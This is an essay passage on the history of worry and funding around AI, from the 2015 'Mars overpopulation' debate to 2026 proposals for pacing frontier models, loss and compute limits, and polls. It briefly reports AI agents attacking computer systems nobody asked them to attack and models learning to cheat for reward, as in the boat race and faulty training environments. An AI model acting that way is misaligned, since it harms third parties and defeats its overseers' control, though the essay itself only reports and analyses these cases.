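Andrew Ng, then running Baidu's research, gave the best-known reply to the warnings in March 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day have too many people, but nobody had landed there yet, so there was nothing useful to do about it. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said the debate was really about religion.

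Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the comparison ignores what AI researchers are trying to do. The world was spending billions to reach human-level AI, so a closer parallel would be a plan to move everybody to Mars without first working out what they would breathe. When people should start on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as how far away the problem is.

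Ng's practical point, that it is hard to make something safe before knowing how it will work, was stronger than his joke. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, reported in 2020 that a main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The cleaning robot and the boat race were better answers to Ng than arguments about the far future, because they showed that current systems already had small versions of the problem.

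In 2016 Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the AAAI, all senior researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never. He presented this in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

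Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe rightly replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, then drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Three-quarters of those who answered expected superintelligence eventually, and Bostrom had never claimed that it was near. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50 per cent chance by 2060 would have ticked "more than 25 years", so the poll was consistent with an estimate like Karnofsky's. It did show that very few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon.

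### Jobs and weapons

Worry about employment came slightly earlier and drew on different evidence. In September 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They pointed out that economists in 2004 had considered driving in traffic too hard for computers, but that Google had announced self-driving cars six years later.

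Frey and Osborne's famous figure is based on informed guesses about 70 occupations, which they labelled as fully automatable or not with help from machine-learning researchers. They trained a statistical model on those labels, using official ratings of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation required, and applied it to 702 occupations. An occupation counted as high-risk if the model gave it a probability of automation above 70 per cent.

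In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers did, which vary a lot between people with the same job title, and estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were highly automatable. Ten years after Frey and Osborne's paper, American unemployment was below 4 per cent, although they had estimated what machines would be able to do, not how quickly employers would buy them. Their ranking of which jobs were most at risk has held up less well. They gave lorry drivers a 79 per cent risk, and writers and most software developers about 4 per cent, but language models have since become much better at writing programs than robots are at most physical work.

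Campaigners against autonomous weapons had also started before most people had heard of deep learning. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and governments began discussing them at the UN in 2014. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers, who warned that weapons able to choose and attack targets without human intervention were feasible "within years, not decades". One example was small armed drones that search for people who fit a description. The researchers expected such weapons to become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, because they need no rare materials, and to be useful for assassinations and ethnic killings. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control.

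Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported thousands of signatures. The campaign did not produce a treaty, but the idea that AI researchers had some responsibility for military uses took hold. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Google's Pentagon contract to analyse drone video with machine learning, and the company decided not to renew it.

### Faces and parrots

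Deep learning's commercial products caused the worry about bias. For *Gender Shades*, published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft tested three companies' programs for telling men from women in photographs. The usual test collections contained mostly light-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the percentage of faces each program got wrong, along with the results of a second test Buolamwini and Deborah Raji ran in August 2018.

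| Company | Light-skinned men | Light-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Dark-skinned women | Dark-skinned women, second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

A single accuracy figure for everybody had hidden these differences. The companies improved their programs within about a year, which suggests that the errors came largely from careless choices of data and testing, and that publicity gave the companies a reason to do better. Better accuracy did not answer the further objection that police and employers might use such programs unjustly even if they worked equally well on everyone.

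Language models raised other concerns. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was one of the first times a laboratory held back a language model because of what the model could do, though many researchers thought the delay was a publicity stunt.

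Emily Bender, Gebru and two co-authors made a broader case against ever-larger models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), responding to the growth from BERT to GPT-3 and beyond. They argued that large models used a lot of energy and mainly benefited people who were already well off. They also argued that developers collected more web text than anyone could examine, and that this text overrepresented young men from rich countries and contained plenty of abuse. A language model stitches together likely sequences of words "without any reference to meaning", they wrote, but readers see fluent text and assume that somebody meant it.

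Gebru was by then co-leading Google's ethical AI team, and Google wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. The dispute made the paper famous and convinced many researchers that companies would not tolerate criticism of their main products.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited a badly wrong estimate that developing one Transformer had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google researchers later calculated that this was about 88 times too high. They also put GPT-3's training at 552 tonnes, however, so the paper's general concern about larger models was reasonable. Its criticism of undocumented data has held up well, since several leading companies no longer disclose even how much text they use. Its comparison of language models to parrots has not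 held up well, because a system that merely recombined familiar phrases could not have reached gold-medal level on new problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. However, today's models owe much of their mathematical skill to reinforcement learning, and Bender and her co-authors were writing about models trained only to predict text.

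## Why did the worry spread after 2022?

Until ChatGPT, the argument over what language models could do was mostly an argument among researchers. By early 2023 tens of millions of people had tried one for themselves. Then, on 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it scored in about the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. (Eric Martínez later reanalysed the result and found the ranking a good deal too high.)

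### A letter asking for six months

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, eight days after GPT-4 came out. Its signers asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They feared propaganda, mass unemployment and, eventually, machines that might replace people. They also thought developers were racing to build systems nobody could understand or reliably control. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

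More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, signed a March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. No laboratory stopped. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month. Nobody outside OpenAI could determine the letter's threshold, because the company had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.

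Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its request was far too weak. Writing in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban, with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. The letter cited a paper on stochastic parrots by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who objected that the signers were worrying about imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and taking other people's writing without permission.

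### What changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind

On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Hinton, 75, had left Google so that he could talk freely about AI's dangers. He had previously thought machines were 30 to 50 years or more away from surpassing people, but he no longer believed this.

Geoffrey Hinton became worried partly because of what the models could do. One of Google's models could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of understanding. The rest of his worry came from his own research into computers that work more like brains. He had assumed that making machines more brain-like would make them better, but he came to suspect that digital networks already had an advantage that brains can never have.

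A company can run 1,000 identical copies of a model and give each a different thousandth of the web. Each copy calculates how its parameters should change to predict its own share better. The copies then all apply the average of those changes, so each one benefits from text it never processed. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each, while the copies exchange billions of numbers at a time. Hinton also noted that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had around a trillion at most, yet the models stored far more facts than any person. Backpropagation might therefore be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does.

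This explains well how models come to know so much. It is weaker evidence that they learn better than people, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words. It also doesn't address whether a machine would want to take control. On that question, Hinton relied on much the same reasoning as Nick Bostrom. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thought language models had no real understanding of the physical world.

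### Extinction and Bletchley Park

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 2015 open letter had attracted nearly everyone by leaving extinction out, so this was a change in what prominent people would sign.

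The worry spread without much change in how likely researchers thought a disaster was. In Katja Grace's surveys, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But in 2023 researchers expected machines to outperform people sooner than they had before. A 5 per cent chance of disaster around 2060 is easy to leave for others to deal with, but that gets harder as the date comes nearer and famous colleagues start talking about the risk.

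Some critics already suspected the companies' motives. Two weeks before he signed, Altman had suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license powerful models, and large companies can get a licence more easily than start-ups can.

Governments took up the subject that November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised little beyond research and further meetings. The summit's more useful results were a scientific report on AI risks, which Bengio led, and voluntary agreements with companies to let governments test new models. Britain and the United States announced institutes to do the testing.

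### From safety to opportunity

The mood had changed by February 2025, when Paris hosted a summit that its organisers called the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told attendees that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office, and DeepSeek had just released R1, which made the American lead look small and made any slowdown seem likely to help China.

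People worried about AI may have helped cause the backlash against their warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought this made a backlash inevitable. It also mattered that the models of those years had caused no catastrophe and that many people found them useful.

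Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a careful case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accepted that AI might matter as much as electricity, but expected its effects to take decades. Developers have to turn a new method into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Each stage limits how fast the effects can arrive. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines to suit them. People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, and they have reason to be cautious. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases.

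Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from this that an AI system's dangerous behaviour would show up in small jobs before it got a big one, because nobody gives an unreliable system control of anything important. They wanted governments to strengthen defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters and software updates. They opposed restricting who can build powerful models, because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and fail badly once somebody evades them.

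Evidence from 2026 supports part of this. Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so review has become the bottleneck. It also concedes that no amount of intelligence can reveal a drug's effects over decades of use without waiting. But AI development is itself an industry, and the new tools spread through it very quickly. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic adopted before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The companies best placed to speed up AI face the fewest of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their argument is weakest here because it treats the pace of invention as separate from the pace of adoption.

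### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September 2026, eight months after criticising the alarmists, Amodei called for a slowdown himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asks companies to improve their models more slowly, rather than stop training, so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was a serious incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

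METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before supports the claim about speed. It is less clear whether this counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's researchers looked at 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and prompted the company's models to suggest what to do next. A separate model, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the colleague's choice 64 per cent of the time. At another 127 moments, when the colleague had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The models were good at catching mistakes but still much worse than researchers at their best, and people were still setting the direction.

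Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

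Current models can even do some of the safety research. In April 2026, in an experiment nobody could have run in 2023, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, although their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

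But the signers of the 2023 letter had also wanted the time for shared safety rules and outside auditors, and nobody needs a deceptive model to set those up. Amodei's own plan starts with outside auditors, three and a half years later:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
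2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need governments' help, since some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

The hard part of a coordinated pause is verifying it. Anthropic had written earlier in the year that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. The arms-control treaties it cited as precedents took decades to build.

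### Whom would a slowdown serve?

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk answered "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

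In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In a newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bankers listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, whereas METR can't punish anyone.

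The point about penalties is stronger than the charge of self-interest. Anthropic itself decided how much of METR's autumn assessment the public could read. The charge of self-interest is harder to settle. A freeze would benefit whichever company is ahead, but Amodei also proposed binding his own company first, and a leader that slows down alone loses some of its lead.

Chinese critics called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei made it easy to see the idea that way when he assured American readers that the United States could keep its lead under pacing. That assurance gives China little reason to join at the third step.

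On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit*).

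The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and immediately uses it to help build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 per cent, to 134 days, while a 90-day wait would lengthen it by at most 75 per cent, to 210 days. The actual delay could be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. The voluntary version is therefore more like a safety inspection than a way to slow development. The delay to pretraining may not slow Anthropic much either, since a lot of recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on existing models.

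Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic complaint that Amodei never really argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone involved does the job carefully.

### A speed limit based on loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that the companies measure their progress by perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that nearly everything a modern model can do draws on what it learned by predicting text, so the quality of its predictions is the best single sign of how far AI has come.

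Companies would promise not to pass certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. He did publish OpenAI's own figures: GPT-3.5 stood at roughly 0.99, and the company's latest models are below 0.8. (These are losses, since a perplexity cannot be lower than 1.)

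Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a general principle in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if it were far beyond human understanding. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description so far, since the proposal gives no number, no date and no one to judge compliance. The published figures are more useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure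 of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for sharing them even though doing so put it at a disadvantage, and quotes a commenter who prefers loss over computing power as a measure, since better methods lower the loss without extra compute.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with three objections. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his best evidence, a comparison of OpenAI's own losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

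| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. In Kaplan's words, it gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

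Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as strong. For example, it might stop pretraining a little early and show the model the remaining text later.

His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers the more likely source of misbehaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that can earn its reward by cheating learns to cheat, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did in 2016.

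These are strong arguments against limiting loss alone, but Pachocki wanted other measurements too. Ivanov calculates from open models that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would still be much more than any other limit has achieved. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies could cheat on those as well by testing a model half-heartedly, so he also wants outside auditors in the laboratories.

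### Computing power as a legal yardstick

Legislators had already settled on a different measure, training compute. It appealed to them because a company can estimate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that no known model had reached. Trump revoked the order, but California adopted the same threshold. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that used it, partly because he argued that a smaller model could be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers of models above the threshold to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the law's threshold, as well as those used for pretraining.

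The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower: it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the threshold, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that did.

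Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If an ability required 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 and methods have become three times as efficient every year since, it required under 4 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, which is below even the European threshold. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it required 10²³.

Lawmakers could accept that if the threshold still covered the strongest models of the day, but Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train suggests that it misses some of them. Grok 4, a weaker model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ and falls well inside California's definition. Anthropic had earlier told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's very largest models may still exceed the threshold.

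The European rules are easier to fix. The European Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department is due to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies according to what they spend on AI research instead, which would cover Anthropic however efficient its training became.

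### Polls, an accord and an election

American public opinion shifted early and then remained stable. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked U.S. adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
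| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |

Nearly all of the rise in worry came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction came in the same months, so the polls can't be used to separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. The figures barely changed when politicians began to emphasise AI's opportunities in 2024 and 2025. People's concerns were also more ordinary than those in the pause letter. In the 2025 survey, half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and slightly more than half expected it to make them worse at thinking creatively.

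By late 2026 governments had partly returned to taking AI safety seriously. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The commitments are voluntary, but they were still a change for an administration that had dismissed AI safety when it took office.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for global oversight of AI since 2023. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to secure an agreement.

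Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on jobs, on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. Groups funded by the AI industry and groups favouring safety rules also campaigned in the races. Any AI bill the new Congress passes will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

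## Did the breakthroughs and the computing power cause the funding and the worry?

The evidence that technical results caused the funding and the worry is indirect, because nobody can rerun the years since 2012 without AlexNet. If the results were the cause, they should have come first, and the people who paid or worried should have given them as reasons. Bigger results should also have brought bigger responses, and neither funding nor worry should have risen much where there were no results. Other causes can pass some of these tests too, as cheap credit also came before much of the boom. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where two explanations predict different outcomes.

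### An email Microsoft did not mean to publish

The order of events is clearest for AlexNet. Its makers had public grants and two gaming cards, so an investment boom could not have produced it, and the bidding for their company began two months after the contest. It is harder to tell whether later results led to the funding or followed from it, because investors paid for the computers that produced them.

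People who announce an investment have reasons to flatter the technology, so their private statements are better evidence of their motives. One of these, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public as a court exhibit. On 12 June 2019, about six weeks before Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. Scott admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's AI researchers competed to produce the most impressive "game-playing stunt". He became "very, very worried" when he saw them use the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

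Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of Google's BERT, even though it had the design, because its computers were inadequate. Meanwhile, models like BERT had raised Google Search's score by 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked. Scott said Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

This is about as direct as such evidence gets, since a funder privately names both a result and a shortage of computing power. But the result mattered to Scott because a competitor had achieved it, and the far more famous AlphaGo had not impressed him. Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's AI investment, yet Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this", which suggests he had already decided. The court copy is also heavily blacked out, so Scott may have given other reasons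 too.

Governments' stated reasons are weaker evidence. Gizmodo reports that South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, promised 1 trillion won for AI soon after Lee Sedol's defeat and called the country lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock". Some of the money was for a research centre reportedly already being planned. As in China, the match may have enlarged or sped up existing plans.

The release of ChatGPT allows a sharper test because it has an exact date. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how far generative AI could affect the work of each company's employees. For example, programmers' tasks are much more exposed than healthcare workers' tasks. They then tracked a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and bet against the least exposed fifth. It earned 5 per cent in the two weeks after the release,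 or 0.44 per cent a day according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI and Finance* (2024).

Both groups of companies faced the same interest rates on the same days, so cheap credit is a poor explanation for the gap. But the test shows which companies investors expected to gain from using AI, and offers little evidence of why anyone paid to build it.

Research advances did not always bring in funding. *Tough Economy Hits AI Startups* cites figures from the research firm PitchBook showing that funding for AI start-ups fell 20.9 per cent in the first half of 2022, compared with a year earlier. During those months, DeepMind published its Chinchilla results and OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Interest rates were rising, and few people outside the field had used either system.

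### Cheap credit, rich platforms and China

Some of the early boom in AI funding was part of a general boom in venture capital. Ma and Zimmermann (2023) note in *Monetary Policy and Innovation* that venture capital of all kinds grew by 20 per cent a year from 2012 to 2021, or about fivefold in total. Over the same period, venture capital for AI companies rose 31-fold, from $8.3 billion to $257.3 billion, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Venture capital for AI companies therefore doubled about five times, and venture capital overall doubled almost half as many times.

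Loose labelling may also account for a little of the rise in AI funding. AI World (2026) finds that the share of American funding rounds tagged as AI peaked at about 7 per cent in 2019 and then fell, possibly because companies had been too quick to describe themselves as AI companies.

Borrowing then became more expensive, as the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to more than 5 per cent between March 2022 and July 2023. NBER's *Monetary Policy, Interest Rates, and Innovation Spending* reports Ma and Zimmermann's estimate, from data for 1969 to 2007, that a rise of one percentage point cuts venture capital by 25 per cent over the next one to three years. Five such cuts, compounded, would remove about three-quarters of it. This calculation is crude, because the estimate comes from a different era and was never meant for a rise this large, but it gives a rough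 idea of what to expect.

AI investment did fall at first, by about half, to $123.6 billion in 2023, so cheap credit had been supporting it. By 2025 it had recovered to $258.7 billion, slightly above the 2021 peak, although interest rates were still far higher than in 2021. All other venture capital fell 69 per cent, from roughly $550 billion in 2021 to $168 billion in 2025, close to the crude prediction, though the pandemic had also inflated the 2021 total through investment in things such as remote work and telemedicine. Something specific to AI must have offset the rise in rates.

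Almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, funding rose for AI start-ups and fell for others. Carta's *It's been a tough year to raise VC* covers Series A rounds, an early stage of funding, among companies that use its software. In the first quarter of 2023, AI companies raised 58 per cent more than in the previous quarter, and the others raised 54 per cent less. AI's share of the money rose from 10 to 27 per cent. Tech Brew (2023) reports a similar rise in AI's share of start-up funding more broadly, from an average of 12 per cent in 2018–2022 to 26 per cent in 2023.

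The OECD puts the 2022 share at 30 per cent, so the level depends heavily on who counts as an AI company, though the direction does not. These figures can't rule out that start-ups of every kind began calling themselves AI companies once the label appealed to investors, or that investors turned to AI partly because everything else had become unattractive.

The large technology companies' profits made the spending on AI possible. Without them, nobody could have paid for data centres on the present scale years before the revenue arrived. But these companies were already rich and had other uses for the money. Facebook, for example, renamed itself Meta in 2021 and was soon losing more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. Machine learning results help explain why the companies chose AI. Profits don't explain the pace of the spending either, since by 2026 the cloud companies' capital expenditure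 was growing about three times as fast as the cash their businesses produced.

The investment figures show little sign of rivalry between the United States and China. American companies received 75 per cent of the world's AI venture capital in 2025 and Chinese companies 5 per cent, though these shares leave out a lot of Chinese state money. The US government's own AI research budget is also tiny compared with private investment.

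Fear of a foreign rival can raise spending even when AI has produced few results, as fear of Japan's computer plan did in the 1980s. This time the rivalry between the United States and China has probably mattered more for policy, by giving politicians a reason to be lenient with AI companies. AI results also intensified that rivalry, with AlphaGo alarming Beijing and DeepSeek's R1 alarming Washington. The rivalry in Scott's email is between two American companies, Microsoft and Google.

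### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Nobody regularly polled the public about AI before the 2010s, so the longest record of worry comes from newspapers. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and mid-2016. (Horvitz had convened the 2009 Asilomar panel.) They found more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three workers on Mechanical Turk to read each one. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was. They also ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed from a list that included better healthcare, job losses and people losing control of AI.

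The share of articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, hit its lowest point in 1995 and rose dramatically from late 2009. The rise began three years before AlexNet, so AlexNet can't have started it. Fast and Horvitz call the cause "unclear", though they mention the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar panel. Self-driving cars, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program and phone assistants all made news before or around the time of AlexNet, and they owed little to deep learning. The press was responding to AI products, and deep learning added to a rise that had already begun.

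Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the 30 years, but some worries grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s, and concern about jobs also rose sharply. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, at the start of an AI winter. This fits the idea that people's worries shift from AI's failures to its power when it seems to be working.

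The data on loss of control are sparse, with 231 mentions in 30 years, or about eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern even if only one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted were mistakes. Requiring two votes removed the mistakes but also excluded 41 per cent of the real cases. As a further check, they trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, where worry about losing control rose in much the same way.

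One of their examples of that worry is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on AI research. It describes the Asilomar panel. Many of the panel's members had wanted to calm people down.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted *Wall Street Journal* articles containing at least one term for AI and one for risk. Their share of the newspaper's coverage rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. An article can contain both terms without warning about AI, so the count measures attention more than fear.

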